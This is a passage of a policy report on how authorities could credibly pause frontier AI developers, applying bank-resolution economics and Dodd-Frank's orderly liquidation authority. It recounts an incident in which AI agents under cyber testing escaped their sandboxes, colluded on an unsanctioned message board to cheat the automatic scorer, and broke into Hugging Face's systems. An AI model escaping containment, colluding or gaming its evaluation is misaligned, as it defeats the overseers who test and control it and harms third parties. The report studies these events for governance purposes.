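# Keeping the authority to pause an AI developer credible when pausing looks ruinous

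## What it means to pause an AI developer, and why the power may go unused

A pause is a temporary, ordered stop to some or all of an AI developer's training, internal use or public release of AI models. The order could come from a government, a regulator or the developer's own board. The developers that matter most are the few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that build "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) cite polling in which half of US adults say that AI development should pause. They also criticize lawmakers who want AI "kill switches" for leaving it unclear who would activate them and what they would shut off.

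An authority with clear power to order a pause may still not use it, because stopping the developer would hurt customers, lenders, staff, the armed forces or the wider economy. A developer that foresees this has a reason to increase the harm a pause would cause.

### What an authority can halt

An order to pause can first take effect during training, when a developer uses very large amounts of computing power to adjust the billions of numbers, or weights, that make up a model. Late in training, the model goes through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and software rewards the attempts that succeed. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week stop to reinforcement learning on the latest models the company meant to release. OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold when the statement appeared on August 18.

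A pause can also cover use inside the company, where staff test a new model and do research with it well before customers see it. A company can stop inference (running a model, as opposed to training it) in some places and not others. OpenAI halted inference in its research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then checked each kind of work separately before letting it resume.

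A halt on release keeps a new model from the public. A halt on service takes a model away from people who already use it, as when Anthropic withdrew two models worldwide in June 2026 after an order from the US government. An authority could also order data centres and cloud companies to cut off the developer's access to computing power.

Different kinds of pause affect different people. Stopping training delays the developer and lets competitors catch up, but a company that runs on last year's model notices nothing for a while. Stopping service affects customers within hours. Estimating the harm from "pausing OpenAI" therefore requires specifying which activity would stop.

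The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July 2026, draws some of these distinctions. It would require large developers to keep the technical means to stop inference, cut off users and shut a system down. It also lists milder steps for the government to consider, such as slowing a system, giving it less computing power, disabling a single capability, or moving the operations that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. The list does not mention training, though a cut in computing power could also pause training.

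Restructuring is a heavier remedy that changes, by order, who controls a developer or how its parts are separated. It can include a sale or a period of public administration. Existing law on technology companies mostly uses lighter remedies. *The Law of Stop*, by the legal scholar Perez (2026), describes orders against a product and orders against a firm. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo-storage company, delete the face-recognition models it had trained on users' pictures without proper consent. After its antitrust case, Microsoft had to operate for years under court-supervised conditions. Neither order changed who owned the company.

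### The Hugging Face break-in

The events of July 2026 give a fairly concrete example of what a pause might be for. OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It ran them as agents, which are models that use tools to carry out a task over many steps, and confined them to sandboxes, computing environments meant to have no route to the open internet. The agents escaped, and between July 11 and 13 they broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, summarises an inquiry by METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk. The inquiry found that about 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board to help each other cheat on the test, and that 700 of them joined the attack,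 most often to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives the dates of several occasions when somebody could have called a stop. On June 27 a monitoring alert led responders to the test and its odd traffic, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On July 5, after an outage, the company took the compromised service offline and began putting fixes in place. Testing resumed on July 7, and the break-in came within a week. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its first public statement that Hugging Face's own security team and agents had stopped the intrusion on their side, without knowing where it came from. OpenAI stopped the tests on July 20, the day it found evidence linking its agents to the attack, and on July 25 it stopped all training and use of the model that had done most of the damage.

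OpenAI had the power to stop the activity on June 27, because it owned the test and controlled the model, but its responders did not think the situation called for a halt. The company now expects on-call teams to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm.

The main model was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so neither a rule about releases nor an order to stop serving customers would have covered it. The bill in Congress might not have covered it either. According to TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026), lawmakers cited the breach as support for mandatory shutdown controls. Yet the bill covers only technology that a company offers to third parties, and only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". A developer's lawyers would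 surely argue that the structured test was still under way after the agents left the sandbox, though one could argue that it ended at that point.

This pause was relatively easy because only a small number of OpenAI staff used the prototype and customers' products were unaffected. Even so, OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" to its frontier research. Anthropic also stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after its own incidents, Fortune (2026) reported. Both companies continued other work during these halts, and the industry has settled on the milder word "pacing", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

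### When nobody has the authority

The companies themselves decided on the July halts. If OpenAI had refused, it is not obvious who could have made it stop, and Perez's study of past incidents suggests that this is common.

Perez worked from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near-harms involving AI, as it stood in May 2026. Perez used 80 incidents to develop the questions, then had two language models from rival companies, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently code the other 1,400. Excluding cases in which AI was incidental to the harm left 1,213. The coding recorded what, if anything, interrupted the system in each case and, if nothing did, whether something could have. Perez resolved disagreements using a procedure fixed beforehand.

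In 972 of the 1,213 incidents, about 80%, nothing stopped the system. A lawsuit or a withdrawal after the harm was complete did not count as a stop. Perez found no case in which a stop was impossible even in principle. In 632 of the 972, a stop was possible, but no one was in a position to trigger it. Of those 632 cases, 506 lacked legal or institutional authority for a stop, and the other 126 lacked the technology, which someone would have had to build first. Perez's typical example of missing legal authority is COMPAS, a program that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. It shaped bail and sentencing decisions for years after critics had documented its inaccuracy and racial skew. Neither the courts that heard challenges nor any other institution halted it.

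Perez concedes that the figure of 506 depends heavily on how one group of harms is classified. Perez counted harms from AI-generated content spread through platforms, especially deepfakes, as legal gaps, reasoning that the main thing missing was a legal duty and a remedy that works across borders. Someone who thought the main obstacle was the lack of a reliable way to screen such content would count many of those cases as technical gaps. The judgments were also hard to make. The two models agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only about 60% of cases, and there is no agreement figure for the split between legal and technical gaps.

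Authority was the missing element in 87% of the gaps involving non-agentic tools but in only 14% of those involving agentic systems, where the technical means to stop the system was usually missing instead. This is weak evidence about agents like OpenAI's, because there were only 35 agentic cases, and of the 30 technical gaps among them, 23 involved vehicles or robots and only six involved software agents.

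The study also counts stops to a particular system in a particular incident, which is much narrower than halting a company. Still, its main result fits the state of the law, since Perez found binding stopping requirements in only seven of forty AI governance instruments.

### When the authority exists and nobody dares to use it

That leaves 340 incidents, 35% of those without a stop, in which somebody could have stopped the system and did not. Perez does not sort these cases by motive, so we can't tell how many resulted from fear, inattention or honest disagreement about the evidence. OpenAI's decision on June 27 looks like a misjudgment of the danger.

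This report concerns a narrower failure, in which the authority sees the danger and believes the conditions for a pause hold, but holds back because of what the pause itself would do. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) distinguish technical control, which is whether anyone can stop a system, from institutional control, which is whether identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide that they should. A government's independence is doubtful because, as they note, it regulates companies that it also depends on for its own operations and sometimes for investment and taxes. They call a stop authority that nobody has used or tested "a claim, not a fact".

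GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public, also took part in the July attack, running with reduced safeguards. Greenblatt estimates that it accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. OpenAI kept the model on sale, arguing that the commercial version's safeguards would have caught the behaviour. OpenAI may well be right. But if it had been wrong, and the model customers relied on every day had been the dangerous one, a regulator considering a pause would have had to weigh the possible harm of leaving it on sale against the certain and immediate harm to those customers, who could complain to their elected representatives.

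Economists call this problem time inconsistency, which means that the best policy to announce in advance is no longer the best one to carry out when the time comes. The threat of a pause is valuable beforehand partly because it makes developers careful. Once the dangerous model exists, the threat has failed to deter, and the regulator weighs only the danger of the model against the disruption of a pause. Developers can foresee this. The authority to pause is credible only if developers expect the regulator to use it when its conditions are met, and a statute alone does not create that expectation.

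There are already signs of this pressure. Rozenshtein (2026) observed in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the US government itself had reason to settle the June dispute quickly, since a prolonged ban could shake confidence in the country's AI industry. The Kill Switch Act would have officials consider the risk that a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. This is sensible, but it gives developers whose models run infrastructure such as the power grid a better argument against a shutdown than other developers have.

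The authority should still not order a pause that would do more damage than the danger it averts. But the size of that damage depends on whether anyone arranged substitutes beforehand, and partly on choices the developer made. Reducing the damage also makes it easier to order a pause for bad reasons, such as punishing a company that has annoyed the government.

### Why banks are the natural comparison

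Governments have faced this problem with large banks. Wages and payments pass through a large bank, and other banks lend to it, so closing it abruptly hurts people who had nothing to do with its mistakes. Officials who had promised not to rescue such banks have repeatedly rescued them, and lenders who expected a rescue had less reason to worry about the risks. After the 2008 financial crisis, legislators in many countries tried to make that promise believable by setting up resolution, an official process that keeps a failing bank's essential functions going while its owners and creditors bear the losses. Pausing an AI developer requires a similar way to stop the dangerous part of its work without shutting down everything that depends on the developer.

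The first difference is that authorities resolve a bank because it is failing, whereas an AI developer may be solvent and thriving when it is ordered to pause. OpenAI and Anthropic were both reportedly preparing trillion-dollar share offerings when they disclosed their training pauses. A developer's success can even be the reason for the pause. OpenAI slowed down partly because it had preliminary evidence that Astra, a forthcoming model, might reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in the company's own safety policy.

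This makes a pause harder to order. A failing bank forces a decision, because depositors leave and the money runs out. Nothing similar forces a regulator to act against a prosperous developer, and doing nothing will usually seem harmless at first. A failed bank's shareholders have also lost most of their money before the authorities step in, while a paused developer's shareholders would lose theirs because of the order and could afford to fight it in court. On the other hand, a solvent developer may be able to keep paying its staff and serving its customers while its training is paused, which a bank that has run out of money cannot do.

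## How a developer can become too costly to pause

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gave the problem of time inconsistency its standard form, and economists who study bank rescues have since worked out many of its consequences. Their models help explain how a company could make itself too costly to pause and why some obvious remedies would fail.

### Houses on a flood plain

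Suppose society would prefer that nobody built houses on a certain flood plain. But once houses are there, the best policy is to pay for dams and levees to protect them. The government could announce that it will never build the levees, and anyone who believed the announcement would stay away. But people can predict that the government will change its mind once there are homes to protect, so unless a law forbids construction, they build the houses and the army's engineers then build the levees.

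Kydland and Prescott make generous assumptions about the government. They assume that everyone agrees on what society wants and that policymakers know the size and timing of their actions' effects. The only complication is that people act partly on what they expect the government to do later, though they don't have to predict it perfectly.

In the two-period version, people make choices x₁ and then x₂, and the government sets policies π₁ and then π₂. The function S(x₁, x₂, π₁, π₂) measures how well society does, while X₁ and X₂ describe how people's choices respond to policy. Kydland and Prescott call a policy "consistent" if in each period it is the best one available, taking past decisions as given and assuming that the government will choose later policies in the same way. By the second period x₁ is history, so the government chooses π₂ to satisfy

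∂S/∂π₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂π₂) = 0.

A government that could bind itself at the start would add another term to the left-hand side:

(∂X₁/∂π₂) × [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂x₁)].

The part before the bracket is the effect of expected later policy on people's early choices. The bracket is the effect of those early choices on society. The consistent policy is also the best one only if one of these effects is zero. On the flood plain neither is zero, because people build houses there when they expect levees, and the houses are expensive to protect.

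The government in this story does worse than it could, even though it is neither short-sighted nor misinformed. When it decides in the second period, nothing makes it consider how people's expectations of that decision affected their earlier behavior. Patents raise the same problem. Once an invention exists, the efficient policy is to let anybody copy it, but few people would recommend that, because it would discourage the next inventor. For an AI developer, x₁ would be how far it makes hospitals, banks and ministries depend on its models, and π₂ would be the government's decision whether to pause the developer.

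### Banks that fail together

A government probably wouldn't build a levee for one house on a flood plain, so each person who builds there gains from having neighbours. Acharya and Yorulmazer, in *Too many to fail*, found a similar incentive among banks. When few banks fail, the survivors can buy them. When many fail at once, the regulator's best choice at that point is to rescue some or all of them. Farhi and Tirole (2012), in *Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts*, summarise the argument as a bank comparing the profit from buying a failed rival with the value of being rescued alongside it. If the rescue is worth more, banks choose similar investments so that they would fail together. Acharya and Yorulmazer found that this incentive is stronger for small banks, whereas the better-known "too big to fail" problem mainly concerns large ones.

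Farhi and Tirole's own model leaves out the buyers. Banks first decide how much cash to keep for a crisis, and keeping more means growing less. In a crisis, distressed banks need fresh money to continue their projects, but they can borrow only against part of what the projects will earn. The central bank can help by cutting interest rates, but this is a blunt tool because it also helps borrowers with worthless projects. That waste is the same whether the cut saves one bank or a hundred. The central bank will therefore not cut rates for one reckless bank, but it may if they are all reckless.

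When the value of keeping the banks running exceeds this fixed cost, two outcomes are possible. If banks expect no help, they keep enough cash, and the central bank has no reason to cut rates. If they expect help, they keep none, and cutting rates becomes the central bank's best response to a crisis. Bankers prefer the second outcome, but society does better under the first. Farhi and Tirole call this collective moral hazard. Moral hazard is the temptation to take more risk when somebody else will bear the losses, and it is collective here because each bank's risk-taking makes a rescue more likely for the others too.

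The proposed remedy is to require banks to hold enough cash, or equivalently to limit their short-term debt, so that the only possible outcome is one without a rescue. Subsidising cash holdings would backfire, because banks would use the saving to grow and the central bank would be even more tempted to rescue them. Breaking up large banks would achieve nothing in the basic model, since many small banks without cash pose the same problem as a few large ones. It could help if a large bank's failure did more damage in proportion to its size, or if press coverage created extra pressure for a rescue.

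Unlike an interest rate, a pause order can target one company, so a deeply entangled developer could avoid a pause without help from its rivals. Smaller developers might avoid one by resembling one another. If a dangerous flaw came from a training method they all used, the regulator would have to stop them all, leaving customers with no alternative. This is plausible, given that OpenAI and Anthropic each halted some training in 2026 after incidents of their own. Sparing a developer also does no immediate harm comparable to the central bank's distortion of interest rates.

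According to Farhi and Tirole, a later paper by Acharya and Yorulmazer suggests discouraging this herding by subsidising healthy banks to take over failed ones. After a crisis, this has much the same effect as rescuing the failed banks, but it gives banks a reason beforehand to take different risks from one another. *Let the Worst One Fail* proposes a tournament in which the government supports the best-performing banks and closes or merges the worst. Because the government still helps the banking system, it doesn't have to make a promise it would later want to break. A regulator facing several dangerous developers could similarly pause the one with the worst safety record and pay its competitors to serve its customers, if the competitors' models were safe enough to keep running.

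### When a threat is believable

*Bail-Ins and Bailouts* (Bernard, Capponi and Stiglitz, 2022) gives an exact condition under which a regulator's threat is credible. In its model, banks owe one another money and some cannot pay. The regulator proposes a "bail-in", in which healthy banks contribute to the rescue because they would lose money if the others collapsed. Each bank accepts or refuses. The regulator then decides whether to make up any shortfall with public money, pay for the whole rescue itself, or walk away. It cannot commit to any of these in advance, and everyone knows every bank's finances.

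Banks contribute to a rescue only if they believe the regulator might walk away. They believe this when walking away would cause no greater losses than a public bailout. Otherwise, they know the regulator will pay, so they refuse to contribute. In 1998, 14 banks put up $3.6 billion to rescue Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund. Bernard and colleagues suggest in an earlier account of the work that the same threat to walk away might not have been credible for Citigroup, when banks had less capital to absorb the losses.

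The pattern of debts between banks matters too. Dense connections spread a small loss thinly, so the regulator can credibly threaten not to intervene. But they also carry a large loss much further, and the threat is then less credible. AI services could behave similarly. Companies that use two AI suppliers can keep operating through a brief halt at one of them, but a long halt might overload the other and spread the disruption to its customers.

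Bernard and colleagues take the connections as given. In practice, banks choose whom to lend to and borrow from, and VoxEU's *Bail-ins and bailouts*, the researchers' own summary of an earlier version, points out that these choices can make a bailout more likely. In Altinoglu and Stiglitz's model, from *Collective Moral Hazard and the Interbank Market* (2020), relatively risky institutions become large and interconnected by selling financial claims to others. In another model, by Tim Eisert and Christian Eufinger and described in IESE Insight, banks exploit "backdoor bailouts" by benefiting from government guarantees given to the banks they deal with. A developer could likewise gain protection by becoming essential to companies the government already protects, such as banks, electricity suppliers and weapons manufacturers.

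### Why planning for failure may not be enough

Making a pause less harmful solves only part of the problem, as Chari and Kehoe (2016) explain in *A Proposal to Eliminate the Distortions Caused by Bailouts*. They assume that private markets are efficient and that some costly bankruptcies happen anyway. A well-meaning government that cannot commit to letting firms fail will rescue them to avoid those costs, and its rescues distort an economy that was working well.

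Rescues do harm through the taxes that pay for them, by letting rescued firms expand at the expense of more productive ones, and by encouraging firms to borrow too much and grow too large. An orderly resolution process, like the one in the Dodd-Frank Act that the US passed after the 2008 crisis, can deal with the first two problems. Firms still have an incentive to borrow and grow, because officials intervene according to the total losses they face, and no firm takes full account of how much it adds to that total. Chari and Kehoe would therefore limit firms' debt relative to shareholders' funds and tax firms according to their size. Their companion article, *Bailouts, time inconsistency, and optimal regulation*, likewise found that resolution powers improve on bailouts but do not replace these measures.

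In *Chari and Kehoe on Bailouts*, Cochrane (2016) doubts that resolution would work even as well as Chari and Kehoe assume. Cochrane expects officials to rescue creditors again when they are "screaming on the phone", and would rather tax debt so that banks rely less on it. In a reply to the post, Chari agreed that a tax would work equally well in their model, and expressed "deep unease" with resolution schemes that give officials so much discretion, because the power to rewrite contracts can also do great harm.

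Setting the right charge is difficult. The Minneapolis Fed's *Taxing Risk and the Optimal Regulation of Financial Institutions* (2010) suggests basing it on the market price of "rescue bonds", which the government would sell and whose payments would depend on how much public help a particular bank received. The price would show how much help investors expected. The idea would be hard to apply to AI because a bailout can be measured in money, but a regulator may quietly decide against a pause without leaving a record.

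### Do AI developers have this incentive?

In late 2025 OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, raised the possibility of a federal "backstop" for the company's finances. The chief executive, Sam Altman, backed away from the idea, and David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, ruled out a bailout. Leicht argues in *How To Grow Too Big To Fail* that OpenAI benefits from seeming too big to fail even if it never receives a bailout, because the impression reassures investors and business partners and makes withdrawing government support look dangerous. The company's deals also create partners who would lobby for it.

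Leicht nonetheless doubts that the government would rescue OpenAI. The company employs few people compared with the carmakers that received bailouts in 2008 and 2009. Other firms could use its computers and staff, and AI is unpopular with voters.

Most of this would also make a pause easier. Leicht argues too that a financial collapse would weaken the claim that AI is strategically vital, since a company that had missed its revenue targets would look less important. That may not apply to a pause, which could come when a developer's models are more capable than ever and the claim that the country can't do without them is strongest. Sacks's reply that the country needs AI but not OpenAI in particular would help only if rivals could take over quickly.

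None of this is evidence that OpenAI signed any deal to avoid being paused, but a developer that only wants customers can become as hard to pause as one that does.

### A worked example

Entanglement is how much others would suffer if the developer stopped, whether this arose by accident or by design. In this invented example, k measures entanglement in whole units, where a unit might be one hospital group or government department that relies on the developer's model and has no backup. A pause would prevent expected harm of 100 and cause society harm of 40 + 20k. The regulator orders a pause if it would prevent at least as much harm as it causes, which happens only when k is 3 or less.

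Normally the developer would settle at k = 2, where a pause would cost 80 and the regulator would order it. The developer puts the chance of a pause at 30% and its own loss from one at 50, so its expected loss is 15. It can add units for 2 each, perhaps by selling to public services below cost. Adding two units brings it to k = 4, where a pause would cost 120 and the regulator would not order it. The developer therefore spends 4 to avoid an expected loss of 15.

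The regulator would have liked to promise beforehand that it would pause the developer at any level of entanglement. If the developer had believed this, it would have stayed at k = 2. But the developer knows that at k = 4 a pause would do 20 more in damage than it prevented.

One remedy is a pause plan, which sets out how essential services would continue and how to contain losses during a pause. Suppose the plan halves the cost of a pause to 10 per unit. The regulator can now order a pause up to k = 6, so the developer moves to k = 7. This costs the developer 10, still less than 15. Another remedy is a charge of 2 on every unit above the natural level. Each extra unit then costs the developer 4, so it reaches k = 4 at a cost of 8, also less than 15.

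| Remedy | Cost of a pause | Level needed to escape | Price of escape | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 + 20k | k = 4 | 2 units × 2 = 4 | Developer escapes |
| Pause plan | 40 + 10k | k = 7 | 5 units × 2 = 10 | Developer escapes |
| Charge | 40 + 20k | k = 4 | 2 units × 4 = 8 | Developer escapes |
| Both | 40 + 10k | k = 7 | 5 units × 4 = 20 | Developer stays at k = 2 |

The cost of escape is the number of extra units the developer needs multiplied by the price of each. Under the plan alone, the developer needs more units but they are still cheap, while the charge alone makes each unit more expensive but two are still enough. With both in force, the developer would have to spend 20 to avoid a loss of 15, so it adds no extra units. It therefore pays no charge, and a pause would cost society only 60.

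A stronger version of either remedy could work alone. A plan that cut the cost per unit by two-thirds would raise the price of escape to 16, and so would a charge of 6. But with the original plan in place, any charge above 1 is enough. Using both lets each be milder, which matters because nobody knows how well a plan will work until someone tries it.

The plan is also risky on its own, because the developer would respond by moving to k = 7 instead of k = 4. If the backup arrangements then failed and the cost per unit returned to 20, a pause would cost 180, compared with 120 without the plan. Farhi and Tirole similarly object to subsidising cash because a measure that makes a crisis easier to survive can encourage firms to grow until the authorities face the same problem again.

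### When the entanglement is innocent

Suppose instead that the developer reaches k = 4 because customers like its product. The regulator still cannot justify a pause, even though nobody has tried to escape one. The pause plan lowers the cost of pausing from 120 to 80, so the regulator can justify a pause. If the developer has no interest in becoming harder to stop, a charge would only discourage useful services.

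If the developer does have that interest, its innocent start makes escape cheaper, because it needs only three more units to reach k = 7. With the charge of 2, these cost 12 in total, less than the 15 it expects to lose. The combination that worked before therefore fails, and the charge would have to exceed 3 to deter it.

A regulator will rarely know a developer's motive, because a cheap contract with a hospital might be charity, marketing or protection against a pause. It would be easier to base the charge on the harm a pause would cause customers than on motive. Customers with tested backups would then add little to the charge.

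Protecting those customers need not encourage recklessness. Dell'Ariccia and Ratnovski (2014), in *Bailouts and Systemic Insurance*, argue that shielding banks from one another's failures can make them more careful, because a bank gains less from prudence when other banks' failures may bring it down anyway. They favour rescues that stop contagion but leave the rescued bank little profit. For AI, the equivalent would be keeping a hospital's service running without protecting the paused developer's revenue.

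### When the harm is uncertain

The regulator will not have a single agreed figure of 100 for the harm. Suppose there is a 45% chance that the question of a pause arises, and the regulator's estimate of the harm is then equally likely to be 60, 100 or 140. At k = 2 a pause costs 80, so the regulator orders a pause if its estimate is 100 or 140, which happens two-thirds of the time. The overall chance of a pause is still 30%.

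Moving to k = 4 no longer gives complete protection, since the regulator would still act on an estimate of 140. Without any remedy, the developer does best to move to k = 6, at a cost of 8, so uncertainty has made it more entangled. But it also has to go further to be safe, and either remedy alone is now just enough to prevent complete escape. With only the charge, complete escape would cost 16 to save 15, so the developer stays at k = 2. With only the plan, it adds one unit to avoid a pause on the lowest estimate and goes no further. These margins are so small that slightly different numbers would reverse the results.

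Uncertainty also lets the developer avoid a pause by disputing the evidence. At k = 2 without a plan, it only needs to persuade the regulator that the expected harm is 79 rather than 100. With the plan, it would have to get the estimate below 60.

### When the regulator cares about its reputation

The regulator has a further reason to pause a developer if backing down now would encourage others to entangle themselves. Suppose it values its reputation for firmness at 30. It will then accept a pause that costs up to 130 to avert a harm of 100, so it goes ahead with the pause at k = 4. The developer responds by moving to k = 5, at a cost of 6. Reputation alone could deter the developer only if it were worth 120 to the regulator, more than the harm the pause would avert. With the pause plan in place, however, a value of 30 is enough without the charge, because the developer would have to reach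 k = 10 at a cost of 16.

Farhi and Tirole reach a similar result for central banks. In one version of their model, banks don't know whether the central banker is "tough" and never rescues anyone, or is prone to bailouts. A rescue shows that the central banker is prone to bailouts, and the next generation of banks then takes more risk. A bailout-prone central banker will therefore imitate a tough one, provided that enough people thought toughness likely to begin with and that the rescue is worth less than the lost reputation. The damage to the central banker's reputation does not grow with the size of the banks in trouble, but the benefit of saving them does. Reputation can thus prevent small rescues without preventing large ones, and a record of pausing minor AI developers might not convince the largest that they would be paused too.

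A regulator can also do damage by trying to look firm. The pause it orders at k = 4 costs society 20 more than the harm it averts, so it is worthwhile only if it deters others. Bernard and colleagues cite work by Todd Keister showing that a commitment never to rescue banks can leave society worse off, even though expected rescues encourage risk-taking. A commitment to pause regardless of the cost could do the same.

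## How orderly liquidation authority and resolution plans work

A regulator whose threats nobody believes can try to build a reputation for toughness or make the threatened act less destructive. The US Congress took the second approach for large financial companies in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Title II created the orderly liquidation authority, a power to put a failing financial company into public receivership. Title I required the largest banks to write resolution plans, also called living wills, which explain how they could fail without wider damage.

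The receiver would be the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the agency that insures bank deposits and takes over banks that fail. Zhang (2026), in *Too Scared to Use*, counts more than 3,500 bank failures since 1933, and the FDIC routinely takes over a bank on Friday evening and reopens it on Monday. But until 2010 the agency could take over only the insured bank, not its parent company or the parent's other businesses. So in 2008 officials could either let a failing financial company go into ordinary bankruptcy, as they did with the investment bank Lehman Brothers, or rescue it with public money, as they did with the insurer AIG.

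A failing bank's parent company should normally go through bankruptcy, and officials can use Title II only if bankruptcy would seriously harm financial stability. A company that is neither a bank's parent nor under Federal Reserve supervision qualifies for Title II only if at least 85% of its revenue comes from financial activities, which rules out AI developers.

### Three keys

Officials call the procedure "three keys" because three bodies must agree before a receivership can begin. Under the U.S. Code's *Systemic risk determination*, the governors of the Federal Reserve and the directors of the FDIC vote separately on whether to recommend one, and each board needs two-thirds of its serving members. With every seat filled, five of seven governors and four of five directors must vote in favor, so three governors or two directors can block the recommendation. The Securities and Exchange Commission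 votes in place of the FDIC if the company is mainly a securities dealer, as does the director of the Treasury's insurance office if it is an insurer.

The third key belongs to the Treasury Secretary, who consults the President and must find that:

- the company is in default or in danger of default;
- its failure under ordinary law would have serious adverse effects on US financial stability;
- no private alternative, such as a buyer, can prevent the default;
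- the effect on creditors, shareholders and others is appropriate, given the benefit to stability;
- receivership would avoid or reduce the damage, taking into account its cost to the Treasury and whether it would encourage excessive risk-taking.

Two further required findings, both more technical, are that the company meets the legal definition of a financial company and that a regulator has ordered it to convert into shares any debt that such an order can convert.

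A company is "in danger of default" if it is about to enter bankruptcy, or if it is likely to lose substantially all its capital with no reasonable prospect of avoiding this, to have debts greater than its assets, or to miss its normal payments. Because these events need only be likely, officials can act before the money has gone. The FDIC's *Overview of Resolution Under Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act* (2024) acknowledges that it is difficult to choose when to act. Officials who act early may close a company that would have recovered, but if they wait, the company may use up the cash and capital that would have paid for an orderly process.

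Under the law, the Secretary "shall" act once he or she has made all seven findings. This is a weak commitment, because nothing compels the Secretary to make the findings or the boards to recommend a receivership. The boards must consider recommending one if the Secretary asks, but they can decline. Officials who would rather avoid a receivership can conclude that bankruptcy would be safe enough, or that a private buyer might still appear.

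The three keys divide responsibility for the decision. A Treasury Secretary who closes a giant bank can point to two boards that recommended it in writing. But requiring their agreement also means more people can block the closure. The procedure need not be slow, since the agencies used a very similar vote at short notice in March 2023 for a different purpose.

### A court with 24 hours to decide

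If the company's directors consent, the Secretary can appoint the FDIC at once. If they refuse, the Secretary must petition the federal district court in Washington. The company gets notice and can oppose the petition. The U.S. Code requires the petition to be sealed and the hearing to be confidential, presumably because news of either would start a run on the company. Anyone who recklessly reveals the case faces a fine of up to $250,000, up to five years in prison, or both.

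The judge considers only whether the Secretary was "arbitrary and capricious" in finding that the company is a financial company and is in default or danger of default. The judge does not review the findings most open to argument, which concern the harm to the economy and the lack of a private buyer. A judge who rejects the petition must give reasons immediately, and the Secretary can then amend and refile it. If the judge has not ruled within 24 hours, the petition succeeds automatically and the FDIC can start work.

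The company has 30 days to appeal, on the same narrow grounds, but no court can suspend the receivership in the meantime. Winning the appeal might therefore do little good, because by then the FDIC would have moved the company's assets, replaced its leaders and publicly announced its failure.

This unusually strong power was controversial from the start. Zhang recounts that the Senate's first version would have left the appointment to a panel of three bankruptcy judges. In the title of a 2014 article, the legal scholars Thomas and Margaret Merrill asked whether the authority was "Too Big for the Constitution?" Most of the safeguards apply after the appointment. The Secretary must notify congressional leaders within 24 hours, and the FDIC must report to Congress and the public within 60 days and update the report at least quarterly. Congress's auditor must also review the decision.

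The financial test probably protects against abuse better than any of these reports. A government that wanted to punish a healthy bank would have to give a judge some basis for thinking the bank was about to fail, and the bank could respond with its accounts. An order to pause a solvent AI developer would need a different test.

### Only the parent company fails

A large banking group is a parent company that owns many subsidiaries, and a single line of business may run through several of them in several countries. If the subsidiaries entered separate insolvency proceedings, the services they share would break down and foreign regulators would seize whatever assets they could. In 2013 the FDIC therefore proposed a strategy called single point of entry, in which only the parent enters receivership.

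The FDIC would set up a bridge company, a temporary company that takes over the failed firm's essential operations. It would transfer to the bridge almost everything the parent owned, chiefly its shares in the subsidiaries and its loans to them. It would also transfer the parent's secured debts and its unpaid bills from suppliers the bridge needs. The parent's own shares and its unsecured debts, mostly long-term bonds, would stay in the receivership, leaving the losses with the old owners and creditors. The FDIC could do all this without the consent of customers, other regulators or a court.

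Suppose a parent company has a stake in its subsidiaries worth 130 and has lent them another 70. It funded both with 100 from shareholders and 100 from bondholders. If the subsidiaries then lose 120, the parent's stake falls to 10. Including the loans, its assets are now worth 80, against debts of 100.

In a receivership, the bridge company takes over the assets, worth 80, but none of the bonds. It can then forgive, say, 50 of the loans to the subsidiaries, which raises their capital from 10 to 60 without new money. The subsidiaries never stop trading. When the FDIC eventually turns the bridge into an ordinary company, the bondholders receive its shares, worth 80, in place of the 100 they were owed. The old shareholders get nothing, so the two groups together absorb the whole loss of 120.

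The example works only because the parent had issued enough bonds. Since 2017 the Federal Reserve has therefore required the eight largest US banking groups to keep a minimum amount of long-term debt at the parent, to absorb losses in a failure. The parent cannot borrow short-term from outsiders, and the rules restrict its derivatives and its guarantees of subsidiaries' debts. Regulators also limit how much of one another's long-term debt of this kind the big banks can hold, because otherwise one bank's failure would damage the others. These rules are meant to put the losses on investors who knew the risk and cannot all demand their money back at once.

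If the losses exceed what the shareholders and bondholders can absorb, the strategy would fail and some subsidiaries would have to go through separate proceedings. Foreign regulators could also decide to protect their own depositors first. To make this less likely, some require the group to keep loss-absorbing funds in the local subsidiary, and they meet regularly with the FDIC to discuss each large bank.

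The term "liquidation" is slightly misleading. The U.S. Code's *Prohibition on taxpayer funding* requires every company that enters receivership to be liquidated, but although the old parent disappears, much of the business would survive under new owners. The FDIC expects to sell or wind down some parts, leaving a business that is smaller and easier to close if it fails again. It expects the process to take at least nine months. The bridge company can last for two years, with up to three one-year extensions.

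### Managers, staff and contracts

The FDIC would dismiss the parent's board, appoint a new chief executive and remove the managers responsible for the failure. It can also try to recover their pay. It keeps a list of vetted people who could take over, since it may have only a weekend to find someone. The new managers would run the company from day to day, while the FDIC kept control of major decisions, such as what to sell and how much to borrow. Nearly all other employees would keep their jobs, because the bank could not operate without them.

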